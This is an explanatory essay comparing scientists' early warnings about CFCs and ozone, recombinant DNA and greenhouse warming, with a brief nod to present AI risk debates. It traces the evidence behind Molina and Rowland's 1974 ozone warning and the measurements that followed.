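# Scientists who warned of technological catastrophe before consensus formed: ozone, recombinant DNA, climate and AI

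## The three warnings and how to compare them

Scientists sometimes warn the public about a technology before most of their own field agrees that the danger is real. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and a month later a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. In 1988 a NASA climate scientist told the US Senate that greenhouse warming had already started. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now warn that their field's work could cause catastrophe, while others in the field disagree. The three earlier episodes have known outcomes and can be compared with this dispute, but the evidence behind each warning was different. The chemists had a theory, the biologists had almost no data on harm, and the climate scientist had a temperature record and a computer model.

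### The three episodes

Ozone is a form of oxygen that collects mainly between 15 and 50 km above the ground, where it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published an article in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Manufacturers valued them because they were non-toxic and hardly reacted with anything. Molina and Rowland calculated that if CFC use continued at the same rate, the ozone layer would shrink by many percent after some decades, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1995) recounted when it awarded them a Nobel Prize. They addressed fellow scientists first, but the prediction soon drew enormous public attention.

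The biologists' warning concerned recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. On 26 July 1974 eleven scientists, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They feared that bacteria carrying new combinations of genes might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects, and they asked scientists worldwide to join them in a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on two types of experiment. The worry had started inside the field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack objected to Berg's own work before Berg published his method in 1972, and Berg put the next stage of it on hold.

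James Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a centre for climate modelling. On 23 June 1988 he told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the earth was warmer than at any time in the instrumental record, that he could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of summer heat waves (Hansen, 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). Washington reached 99°F that day, a record for the date. Time magazine called Hansen perhaps the most prominent scientist willing to say outright that the greenhouse effect had moved from theory to fact.

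### Timeline, 1970 to 1995

The ozone dates below come mostly from the Academy and the recombinant DNA dates from the National Library of Medicine. Two entries come from other sources: *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) for the 1985 ozone convention, and *A Skeptic's Guide to Global Warming*, a George Mason University web page, for the 1979 climate estimate.

| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
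| 1970 | Ozone | Paul Crutzen shows that nitrogen oxides speed the breakdown of ozone |
| 1971 | Ozone | Harold Johnston points out that a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft might threaten the ozone layer |
| January 1973 | Recombinant DNA | Berg organises a conference on laboratory biohazards at Asilomar, California |
| Summer 1973 | Recombinant DNA | Participants at a Gordon Conference, a specialist research meeting, ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards |
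| April 1974 | Recombinant DNA | Berg convenes a small group at MIT, which produces the letter |
| June 1974 | Ozone | Molina and Rowland publish their CFC calculation |
| July 1974 | Recombinant DNA | The Berg letter appears in *Science* |
| February 1975 | Recombinant DNA | About 150 scientists meet at Asilomar to consider whether the moratorium should end |
| July 1976 | Recombinant DNA | The US National Institutes of Health issues guidelines for the research |
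| 1979 | Climate | A National Academy panel under Jule Charney estimates about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, for a doubling of carbon dioxide |
| 1985 | Ozone | Governments adopt a convention on protecting the ozone layer; Joseph Farman and colleagues report a drastic loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1987 | Ozone | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol, which controls CFC emissions |
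| June 1988 | Climate | Hansen testifies to the Senate |
| 1988 | Climate | The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| 1990 | Climate | The IPCC publishes its first assessment |
| 1995 | Climate | The IPCC's second assessment finds a "discernible human influence on global climate" |
| October 1995 | Ozone | Crutzen, Molina and Rowland win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry |

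### What consensus means and how to date it

Consensus in a science is broad agreement among the field's active researchers. It does not require unanimity. The 1975 Asilomar meeting, for example, reached its conclusions over some participants' objections. Consensus is also not proof. In *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change*, Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992) called the degree of consensus "at best, an imperfect indicator of scientific uncertainty". Researchers can agree on one claim within a subject and disagree on another, so the question of whether "climate scientists agreed in 1988" has no single answer.

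Formal assessment reports give the clearest dates. Several hundred scientists from 25 countries prepared and reviewed the IPCC's *Climate change* (1990). It found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over a century and that this amount was broadly consistent with climate models. It left open whether greenhouse gases had caused the warming, as the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 later explained. The panel did not write that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence until 1995. Formal agreement on the cause therefore came seven years after Hansen's testimony, and its wording was more guarded than his.

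Assessments are also an imperfect measure of scientific opinion, because scientists do not settle every word. Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman, told a UN climate meeting that governments had discussed the paragraph containing that 1995 finding extensively before agreeing on it, according to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996). Assessments take years to write, too, so most researchers had probably made up their minds before the date on the cover.

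Published dissent helps to fill the gap if one checks what the dissenters disputed. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, the climatologist Stephen Schneider named several critics who had written in newspapers since the previous summer. One of them, the statistician Andrew Solow, accepted that the world had warmed and doubted only the link to greenhouse gases. Much of the remaining dispute was about the drought of 1988, which many reporters believed Hansen had blamed on the greenhouse effect, although he had said the opposite. In Schneider's view this was an artificial debate, and anyone counting hostile articles from those months would overestimate the disagreement among climate scientists.

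For the two warnings of 1974, the evidence of scientific opinion comes more from letters, meetings and published criticism. Two later accounts suggest that neither field was settled. The National Library of Medicine records that many scientists protested against the Berg letter, and the Academy reports that many researchers criticised the CFC calculation and still more were seriously concerned.

Surveys seem to be the most direct measure of agreement among scientists. Stewart and colleagues combined 43 questions from five surveys of climate opinion and computed, for each topic, roughly what share of respondents had picked the most popular answer. Agreement was lowest, at 58.0%, on whether current evidence substantiated that human-caused warming was occurring. Hansen had made a similar claim to the Senate three years earlier. Yet in one of the same surveys, 95.8% of respondents accepted the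 greenhouse principle, that adding such gases would trap heat and warm the climate. Hansen was therefore ahead of his colleagues in claiming that human-caused warming was already occurring, but most of them shared his view of the greenhouse principle.

These figures deserve some caution. In one survey 81.4% of respondents said that the world had warmed over the past century, and in another only 60% did, partly because the second offered "don't know" as an answer. Stewart and colleagues' own survey drew 118 volunteers from a computer network with more than 4,000 subscribers, and nine in ten of the volunteers lived in the United States or Canada. Averages can also mislead. A 1978 National Defense University study pooled experts who expected cooling with experts who expected warming and reported the middle of their forecasts as a finding.

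Asking scientists what their colleagues think is not a reliable way to measure consensus, because their own opinions can influence their answers. Stewart and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that consensus extended only to "relatively trivial points". Those who doubted the IPCC's forecast tended to agree, while those who shared it tended to disagree.

Agreement on policy is the hardest to interpret. Schneider told Congress that consensus was weakest on whether to act at once, but Stewart and colleagues found more agreement on policy than on any other topic, at 78.7%. They suspected that much of this was "empty agreement", since the questions asked whether countries should cut emissions without mentioning how or at what cost. Surveys have since become simpler and much larger. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes how, in June 2023,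 a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists to respond to a single statement on a five-point scale. This approach removes some of the sampling problems, but the choice of statement still matters as much as it did in 1991.

### Four questions for every case

A fair comparison puts the same four questions to each warning:

1. What evidence did the scientists have in hand?
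2. How confident did they say they were, and about exactly which claim?
3. What did they ask other people to do?
4. What did later evidence show?

The second question needs more care than it seems to. Hansen's famous 99% figure expressed his confidence that the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause, but gave no number. Less than a year later Schneider, a sympathetic expert, described the 99% as covering both the trend and its cause. Since even a fellow climatologist merged the two claims, a newspaper summary is poor evidence of what any scientist claimed.

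Requests for action should be compared separately because they do not follow from the science alone. Berg and colleagues wanted certain experiments to stop. Hansen made a much more confident claim, but he ended his prepared statement by asking only for better climate models and more observations. Schneider told Congress that whether a given amount of knowledge justifies urgent action depends on which mistake one fears more, and that waiting for more evidence is also a value judgment.

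### Possible harm, expected harm and present harm

Warnings also differ in whether the scientist claims that harm is possible, that it will follow if nothing changes, or that it has begun. Public argument often shifts from one claim to another, usually when a critic answers "this could happen" with "there is no sign of it happening".

Berg and colleagues claimed only that harm was possible. They wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", since few experimental data existed. Molina and Rowland forecast that ozone loss would follow if CFC use continued. An undamaged ozone layer in 1974 would not have refuted them, because they had calculated that the loss would come decades later. Hansen told the senators that the greenhouse effect "is changing our climate now".

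The fit is not perfect. Hansen also showed model projections for later decades, which are conditional forecasts like the chemists'. The changes he said had begun, a warming and a shift in the odds of hot summers, were some way short of catastrophe. The ozone forecast likewise concerned a loss of ozone, and the damage to living things from extra ultraviolet light was a further step.

### Mechanism, detection and attribution

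Each type of claim needs its own evidence, and three terms describe most of what scientists can offer. A mechanism is a step-by-step account of how a cause would produce the harm. For example, a driver can work out before morning that headlights left on overnight will drain the car's battery and the engine will not start. Predicting how soon the battery will fail also requires numbers, such as the current the lamps draw and the charge the battery holds. A conditional forecast depends on both the steps and the numbers, and either can be wrong.

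Detection means showing that a change is larger than natural variation would plausibly produce. A commuter whose journey normally takes between 25 and 35 minutes learns nothing from one trip of 38. If the journey takes 50 minutes every day for three weeks, the commuter has detected a change but still doesn't know why it happened. The IPCC (2007) defined detection for climate as a demonstration of change "without providing a reason for that change". Its later wording covers any "considered system", according to ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, so the idea also applies to an ozone record or to illness among laboratory workers. Failure to detect a change does not prove that nothing is happening, because the effect may still be small compared with the usual variation, or the investigators may be measuring the wrong thing.

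Attribution means showing what caused a detected change. Suppose someone switches soap and a few days later gets a rash on their hands and wrists, where the soap touched the skin. If they have taken no new medicine and eaten nothing unusual, there is a decent case that the soap caused it, and the case would be stronger if the rash cleared after two weeks without the soap. Climate scientists have no second Earth on which to run such a trial. The IPCC therefore asks that the change match what the proposed cause would produce and not match other plausible explanations that leave that cause out. Claims that harm has begun need both detection and attribution, so they are the most open to being checked against data when they are made.

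### Correct warnings and reasonable warnings

A warning is correct if later evidence confirms what it claimed. Whether it was reasonable depends instead on the evidence available at the time, the confidence the scientists expressed, and how the burden of what they asked for compared with the harm that ignoring them could cause. A doctor who finds a suspicious lump and orders a biopsy has acted reasonably even if the lump proves harmless. An acquaintance who glances at the same lump and announces that it is cancer has no grounds for saying so, even if it turns out to be true. Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge the two separately, so the four questions begin with the evidence available at the time and end with the later evidence.

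Claims of possible harm are almost impossible to refute as worded. "This might be dangerous, and we cannot yet tell" can accurately describe what people know at the time, even if every later test finds nothing. The useful test is therefore whether the hazard existed.

A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that later evidence shows was absent or negligible. People often confuse it with a warning of a real hazard that did no damage because somebody acted in time. Suppose a household smells gas, shuts the valve and opens the windows, and nothing explodes. The family may have stopped a real leak, or the smell may have come from the drains. The intact house is consistent with both, but an engineer who finds a cracked gas pipe can confirm that there was a leak. Similarly, when people have acted on a warning, the absence of harm afterwards can't show that it was a false alarm, so someone has to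 examine the hazard itself.

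## Ozone: what chemical theory could show in 1974

Molina and Rowland's warning grew out of curiosity about what happens to a gas in the atmosphere. In January 1972, Rowland heard at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, that the British scientist James Lovelock had found a CFC in the air of both hemispheres. Rowland and Molina (2001) recalled in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* that the compound was new to the earth's atmosphere, so its fate was an obvious question for a chemist.

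Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of such gases. He detected trichlorofluoromethane, or CFC-11, near his home in western Ireland, and then in every air sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica. The atmosphere held roughly as much of the gas as manufacturers had ever made, according to Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), which meant that very little of it was disappearing. In his 1973 report in *Nature*, Lovelock wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". He later found this to be completely wrong, according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. Molina later learned that other groups of scientists had also considered the question and decided there was nothing to worry about, because the gases were extremely stable, safe to breathe, and present in the air at only parts per trillion.

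Molina joined Rowland's laboratory in 1973 and chose the problem from several on offer. Neither man had much experience of atmospheric chemistry.

### How ozone forms and absorbs ultraviolet light

Ordinary oxygen molecules contain two atoms and ozone molecules contain three. In 1930 the British scientist Sydney Chapman explained the ozone layer with four reactions:

- O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O
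- O + O₂ + M → O₃ + M
- O₃ + ultraviolet light → O + O₂
- O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

Ultraviolet light splits an oxygen molecule, and each loose atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone. M stands for any nearby molecule that carries off the excess energy. Ozone then absorbs ultraviolet light and breaks apart, but the atom it releases usually joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone again. The absorbed energy becomes heat, and the new ozone can absorb more light. Ozone is permanently lost only in the last reaction, when a loose atom meets an ozone molecule and both turn back into ordinary oxygen.

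Oxygen and ozone together block all sunlight with wavelengths shorter than about 290 nanometres (billionths of a metre; visible light runs from 400 to 700). Biologists worry mostly about UV-B, the band between 290 and 320 nanometres. Some of it already reaches the ground, and more would if the ozone layer thinned.

Chapman's scheme satisfied scientists for about thirty years. In the 1960s they noticed that the atmosphere held less ozone than the four reactions predicted, as Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explained. Some other process had to be removing it. Paul Crutzen showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides could account for the gap:

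- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
- NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide (NO) used in the first, so NO acts as a catalyst and a small quantity can destroy a great deal of ozone. Crutzen proposed a year later that the nitrogen oxides came from nitrous oxide, a gas released by microbes in soil and seawater. Nitrous oxide is nearly inert near the ground and drifts up to the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone, where it breaks down. CFCs reach the stratosphere in the same way. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995), the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said that nobody before Crutzen had realised that reactive chemicals could reach the stratosphere in an inert form.

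### From the ground to the stratosphere

Most gases released at ground level do not last long, because sunlight breaks them up, rain washes them out, or they react with hydroxyl (OH), a highly reactive fragment that oxidises most carbon compounds. *Methane and Chlorocarbons in the Earth's Atmosphere* (Rowland, 1985) describes how Molina and Rowland considered each process for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Both gases are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, hardly dissolve in water, and do not react with hydroxyl. The few ocean measurements available gave no sign that seawater was taking up large amounts, and removal by living things seemed unlikely.

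An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks a possibility. Molina and Rowland had a partial safeguard against this. Comparing past production with the amounts already in the air showed that CFC-11 lasted more than 10 years and CFC-12 more than 30, whatever was removing them. They wrote that the stratosphere would therefore matter even if other removal processes were found.

The gases mix upwards with the rest of the air, and above about 15 km the mixing is slow. At 30 km a CFC molecule has more than 98% of the atmosphere and about 80% of the ozone beneath it. Ultraviolet light of around 175 to 220 nanometres still penetrates to that height, through a gap between the wavelengths that oxygen absorbs strongly and those that ozone does. The light knocks off a chlorine atom:

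- CCl₃F (CFC-11) + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl
- CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

Molina and Rowland expected CFCs to break apart and release chlorine between 20 and 40 km, mostly at 25 to 35 km. At 30 km a molecule of CFC-11 survives for about a month and one of CFC-12 for about a year. They calculated much longer average lifetimes, 40 to 150 years across the two gases, because very few molecules are that high at any given time. They expected the remaining fragments to release more chlorine, so that each CFC molecule would supply two or three chlorine atoms in total.

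### The chlorine cycle

The next question was what the chlorine would do. Laboratory measurements suggested that at 30 km nearly every chlorine atom would react with ozone, and that the product, chlorine monoxide (ClO), would then meet a loose oxygen atom:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂
- Overall: O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

The overall reaction is the same as Chapman's last one, but chlorine makes it much faster. The first step removes an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine to start again and removes an oxygen atom that could have formed another ozone molecule.

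Rowland later quantified the cycle. The first step takes about a second and the next about a minute. After roughly 1,000 rounds, the chlorine atom reacts with methane instead and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl eventually breaks up the hydrogen chloride and releases the chlorine for another 1,000 rounds. The whole sequence repeats about 100 times before the chlorine sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it, so one atom destroys around 100,000 ozone molecules. With a million tons of CFCs entering the air each year, the total loss could be large. The 1974 paper in *Nature* described the cycle and its interruptions but did not include these counts.

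Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle some months earlier, in 1973. They were thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, and did not connect the cycle with CFCs. Molina and Rowland worked it out independently, then heard of the earlier work from Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, and cited it in their paper. Their paper added that CFCs, which were already in the air, were a very large source of chlorine.

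### The accumulation sum

Molina and Rowland also estimated how much CFC the atmosphere would eventually hold. If the average molecule lasts T years, the atmosphere loses about 1/T of its stock each year. With constant emissions the stock grows until the yearly loss equals yearly production:

eventual amount ÷ T = yearly production

eventual amount = yearly production × T

In 1974 the air held about five years' production of chlorofluorocarbons at that year's rate. If production stayed constant, the amount in the air would eventually equal annual production multiplied by the gases' lifetime in years. A lifetime of 50 years therefore gives 10 times the 1974 level and a lifetime of 150 years gives 30 times, which is the "10–30 times" in the *Nature* paper. The paper's shortest calculated lifetime, 40 years, gives 8 times.

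The threefold gap between 10 and 30 makes the forecast look vaguer than it was for the near future. Starting from five years' production, the amount after t years of constant emissions is

yearly production × [T − (T − 5)e^(−t/T)]

After 10 years, the build-up reaches 2.6 times the 1974 level with a 50-year lifetime and 2.9 times with a 150-year lifetime. After 50 years, it reaches 6.7 and 9.2 times that level. Uncertainty about the lifetime therefore had little effect on the first decade or two of the forecast but a large effect on the final level.

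Lifetime also determines how fast the atmosphere recovers. If all emissions stopped, half of the gas would still be there after 35 years in one case and 104 years in the other. Ozone loss would get worse for a while, because CFCs already released would still be rising into the stratosphere. In *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, Lubkin (1975) reported model results in which ozone fell to its lowest level ten years or more after the last emission.

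Assuming constant emissions was a simplification, but a conservative one given recent growth. US production of fluorocarbons had grown by 8.7% a year between 1961 and 1971, fast enough to double in a little over eight years.

### The comparison with supersonic aircraft

In the *Nature* paper, Molina and Rowland compared CFCs with supersonic airliners, a threat to ozone that atmospheric scientists had already studied, instead of estimating how much ozone CFCs would destroy. The airliners would fly in the stratosphere, where their hot engines would make nitric oxide from the nitrogen and oxygen in the air. Johnston's 1971 warning about such a fleet relied on the same reactions that Crutzen had described.

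Historians disagree about how much this warning achieved. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, write that the results of a large government study, published in 1975, influenced the decision to shelve American plans for such fleets. Johnston told Physics Today that Congress had already ruled against the aircraft by the time he completed his work. If he was right, the chemistry did not cause the plans to be shelved, though it may have helped keep them shelved. Either way, the dispute led to a great deal of research. The US Department of Transportation spent $21 million on its three-year study, other agencies spent an estimated $60 million more, and over a dozen groups modeled what nitrogen oxides would do to ozone.

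Molina and Rowland could therefore compare CFCs with aircraft exhaust. One of those calculations had found that aircraft adding 50 million molecules of nitric oxide per second above each square centimetre of the earth would reduce total ozone by 6%. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second over the same area. This was similar to the natural supply of nitric oxide, another catalyst that destroys ozone, which was between 25 and 150 million molecules. Chlorine also looked like the more efficient catalyst, since chlorine monoxide reacts with oxygen atoms six times faster than nitrogen dioxide does.

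Multiplying 6% by six to predict a 36% loss would be wrong, because chlorine is bound in hydrogen chloride part of the time, and chlorine monoxide can also react with nitric oxide, which interferes with both cycles. Molina and Rowland called the overall effect complex without elaborating. The comparison made a serious loss plausible but didn't show how large it would be, and the 6% itself came from a model.

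### Measurements, calculations and assumptions

| Part of the argument | What the chemists had in 1974 |
|---|---|
| CFCs in surface air | Field measurements by Lovelock and others |
| Yearly CFC production | Industry statistics |
| Ultraviolet absorption by CFCs | Laboratory measurements, including their own |
| Speed of the main chlorine reactions | Laboratory measurements |
| Ultraviolet light at 30 km | Estimates that might be off by a factor of two or three |
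| Speed of upward mixing | A simplified model, with substantial uncertainty |
| Hydroxyl in the stratosphere | A rough estimate |
| CFCs or any other chlorine compound in the stratosphere | No measurements |
| Reactions on particles in the stratosphere | Almost no knowledge |

Molina and Rowland used a one-dimensional model of mixing, which treated the whole atmosphere as a single column of air and represented winds and turbulence by one number at each height. They tried a range of values for these numbers because the CFC lifetimes and the rate at which chlorine formed depended on them.

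These gaps affected some parts of the theory more than others. The claim that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and release chlorine depended only on their stability near the ground and their known response to ultraviolet light. A poor estimate of mixing would change the timing by some decades. The amount of ozone lost was much less certain because it depended on how long chlorine stayed in its active forms, which in turn depended on hydroxyl and on every reaction that could temporarily remove chlorine from the cycle. The two chemists expected sunlight to break up most products of those reactions quickly. They also assumed that one product, chlorine nitrate, would be too scarce to matter, but withdrew that assumption in 1976.

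Their calculations covered only reactions between gases. They wrote that "essentially nothing is known" about how chlorine might react with solid or liquid particles in the stratosphere. Leaving out these reactions could make an estimate of ozone loss too high or too low, since particles might remove active chlorine or produce more of it. Reactions on particles later proved essential to the formation of the Antarctic ozone hole, which nobody predicted in 1974.

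All the evidence for the warning therefore concerned the mechanism. Physics Today later described it as "scanty evidence at the time", which is accurate for the stratospheric data but slightly understates the strength of the laboratory chemistry.

### From the journal to the press conference

Most of the confident language in the *Nature* paper concerned chemistry. In the summary, the two men stated flatly that chlorine from CFCs "leads to the destruction of atmospheric ozone". They were more careful about the consequences. They thought it "quite clear" that the atmosphere could absorb only a finite amount of chlorine, and that "important consequences may result". They wrote that this capacity was "probably not sufficient" if emissions continued at the current rate. They asked for more accurate estimates "in the immediate future", attached no probability to any of these statements, and did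 not mention skin cancer or a ban.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper when it was published. Molina later found this unsurprising, because it was about an invisible gas, an invisible layer and invisible rays, and its title began "Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes". Rowland had wanted to publish in a scientific journal first because he thought the claim would not be believable if it started in a newspaper. During July and August, the two men wrote a much fuller, 150-page report for the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded the laboratory. They took five copies to an American Chemical Society meeting in September 1974 and had to distribute about 250 more within a few weeks.

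A press conference at that meeting made the story national news. Rowland (1987) wrote that the American Chemical Society organised it. Andersen and colleagues instead wrote that the pair presented their findings at a meeting of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an industry body, with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Rowland's version is more likely to be right. He and Molina both said they had presented at the Society's meeting when they lectured together in 2000. Lubkin called the industry body the Manufacturing Chemists Association in 1975, so the name in the later history does not match the one in use at the time. A trade association that included CFC makers would also have been unlikely to host a call to boycott their products.

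According to Andersen and colleagues, who draw on a 1993 book, Molina and Rowland told journalists that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They also warned that it could cause genetic mutations, crop damage and possibly drastic changes in climate. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays such as hairspray, deodorant and insecticide. By their own later account, they also agreed that nobody should be releasing CFCs into the atmosphere at all.

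The figure of 80,000 cancers assumed a 10% loss of ozone and involved a delay of several decades, both of which a newspaper reader who remembered only the number would have missed. The link from ozone to cancer rested on separate evidence. Non-melanoma skin cancers were more common at latitudes with stronger ultraviolet light, and experimenters had produced skin cancers in animals with extra ultraviolet light.

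Rowland's own forecast made 10% a reasonable example. If emissions continued at the 1972 rate, he expected ozone depletion to eventually level off at 7 to 13%. (Physics Today's later account gives the 1974 rate, which would be somewhat higher.) Lubkin reported that he still stood by this range in October 1975. By then at least five other groups had run full calculations for CFCs, and Lubkin reported that the results agreed within a factor of about two. The groups had estimated the sunlight separately and handled the chemistry in different ways, so a simple error in Rowland's arithmetic was unlikely. But they relied on much the same laboratory measurements of reaction rates, and new measurements would soon push the forecasts up and down together.

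The request for action focused on spray cans, though the theory might have justified a broader one. CFCs from a refrigerator do the same damage as those from a spray can once they escape, but about half of all CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into sprays, which release the gas with every use. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were possible substitutes. Giving up CFC hairspray was a much smaller burden than giving up refrigeration, which made it easier to defend acting on a theory that no one had yet checked in the stratosphere. Manufacturers saw more at stake, since CFC production was worth about $2 billion in 1974 and the industry valued the businesses that depended on it at $200 billion.

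The government reacted quickly to the publicity. In late October the National Academy of Sciences convened a five-member panel, including Rowland, to judge how urgent the problem was, and a House subcommittee held hearings in December.

### The objection that it was only a hypothesis

CFC manufacturers answered that nobody had shown any harm. In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said there was "no experimental evidence" that its Freon gases or similar compounds had depleted the ozone layer. It promised to stop making the offending products if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. It added that even if the theory was correct, no significant effect would occur during the three years needed to settle the question. DuPont's advertising that year also warned against letting a valuable industry be "hypothesized out of existence", as quoted in *The man who helped alert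 the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute to Rowland by the environmental campaign group EIA.

As DuPont said, no one had observed a loss of ozone, but the large losses were forecast for decades later. Lubkin cited calculations that CFCs had so far reduced global ozone by 2% at most. A loss that small would have been very hard to detect because ozone levels already varied so much. At middle latitudes they varied by 10% from day to day in winter and by 25% between seasons. Over the northern hemisphere, ozone had risen by 5 to 10% between 1955 and 1970, for reasons that most scientists thought were natural.

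The promise about three years was weaker than it sounded. By the accumulation calculation, three more years of constant production would have raised the amount of CFCs in the air by more than half, and most of that gas would have stayed there for decades. The delay might have done little to the ozone layer at first, but it would have committed the layer to further losses. DuPont could fairly reply that this reasoning assumed the theory was correct.

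Some of the resistance came from scientists. Lovelock, whose measurements had started the inquiry, thought Rowland was going too far and called for a "bit of British caution", according to the New Statesman (2012). Almost no university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak for nearly a decade, which the magazine attributes to his support for a ban. The lack of invitations may therefore reflect objections to his campaigning, and it does not show how many of his colleagues thought the theory was false.

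Rowland replied that the manufacturers' position was hypothetical too, since they had no data to support their assumption that they could safely release CFCs. DuPont had come close to conceding this in 1972, when it invited other producers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons. In the invitation, DuPont noted that almost a billion pounds of the gases escaped each year, that they might be accumulating in the air, and that it was "prudent that we investigate" any effects on plants and animals.

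The reply was fair about the burden of proof, but it provided no evidence that CFCs were dangerous. For that Rowland had to rely on the chemistry, which supported the hypothesis that CFCs were harmful better than the alternative. He could point to laboratory measurements for most of the steps between a spray can and a lost ozone molecule. CFCs would be harmless only if some process removed them before they reached the stratosphere or made their chlorine harmless once they got there, and the manufacturers could not identify such a process. One might still have existed. Scientists could look for signs of it by sending up empty sample flasks on a balloon, long before any loss of ozone was large enough to detect.

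## Ozone: what measurements showed from 1975 onwards

In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons carrying evacuated flasks, with pressure-sensitive valves that let in air high in the stratosphere. The amount of CFC-11 in the samples fell with altitude in close agreement with Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculations, as Rowland recounted in his Nobel lecture. The samples confirmed that CFCs reach the stratosphere and that sunlight breaks them up at about the expected heights, but did not show what the freed chlorine did next. In 1976 the chemist James Anderson dropped an instrument through the stratosphere and detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone.

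It took longer to rule out an overlooked process that removed CFCs near the ground. Scientists refined Molina and Rowland's 1974 comparison between past production and the amount still in the air. They sampled at remote sites because nearby emissions raise CFC levels in city air. In the northern hemisphere, CFC-11 rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. By 1995 the comparison gave average lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, both within the ranges that the chemists had calculated twenty years earlier. A large sink near the ground would have made these lifetimes much shorter. Some of the best evidence for this part of the theory came from the first network of stations that tracked the gases, which chemical manufacturers funded.

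### The federal task force of 1975

In January 1975, before these results were available, the US government set up a task force of federal departments and agencies, which reported in June. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) found "legitimate cause for serious concern". It estimated that past CFC emissions had probably reduced ozone by 0.5 to 1%, and possibly by 2%. Even if all emissions stopped, the loss would grow to between 1.3 and 3%. If they continued at the 1972 rate, it would eventually reach about 7%. The task force added that these calculations could prove wrong if researchers discovered a major unknown process that removed chlorine atoms, or so much natural chlorine in the stratosphere that the industrial share hardly mattered.

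The task force also estimated that average ozone levels would have to drop by 5 to 10%, and stay down for several years, before scientists could attribute the loss to human activity with reasonable statistical confidence. Recovery could then take a century or more.

The task force recommended restricting CFC-11 and CFC-12 to existing cooling equipment and to uses that did not release them into the air, unless new evidence removed the concern. It made this conditional on the National Academy of Sciences reaching a similar judgment, in which case it thought restrictions could take effect by January 1978.

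### Why the Academy's estimate kept changing

The Academy published four estimates of steady-state depletion, the loss that constant emissions would eventually produce.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7.5% | Chlorine nitrate proved more stable than chemists had assumed |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl proved much faster |
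| 1982 | 5 to 9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl proved faster |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Further revisions to the reaction rates |

All four depended on how much of the stratosphere's chlorine was active at any time and how much was stored in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Three reactions explain most of the changes:

- ClO + NO₂ + M → ClONO₂ + M (chlorine nitrate stores chlorine)
- OH + HCl → Cl + H₂O (hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride)
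- HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂ (a related fragment, HO₂, produces hydroxyl)

Molina and Rowland withdrew their assumption about chlorine nitrate in 1976, when they and their colleague John Spencer reported that the compound lasted longer than expected. It therefore kept both chlorine and nitrogen dioxide bound, which lowered the predicted ozone loss. The Academy postponed its report by several months so modellers could redo their calculations. The two chemists had published a result that weakened their own public warning, which counts in favour of their reliability.

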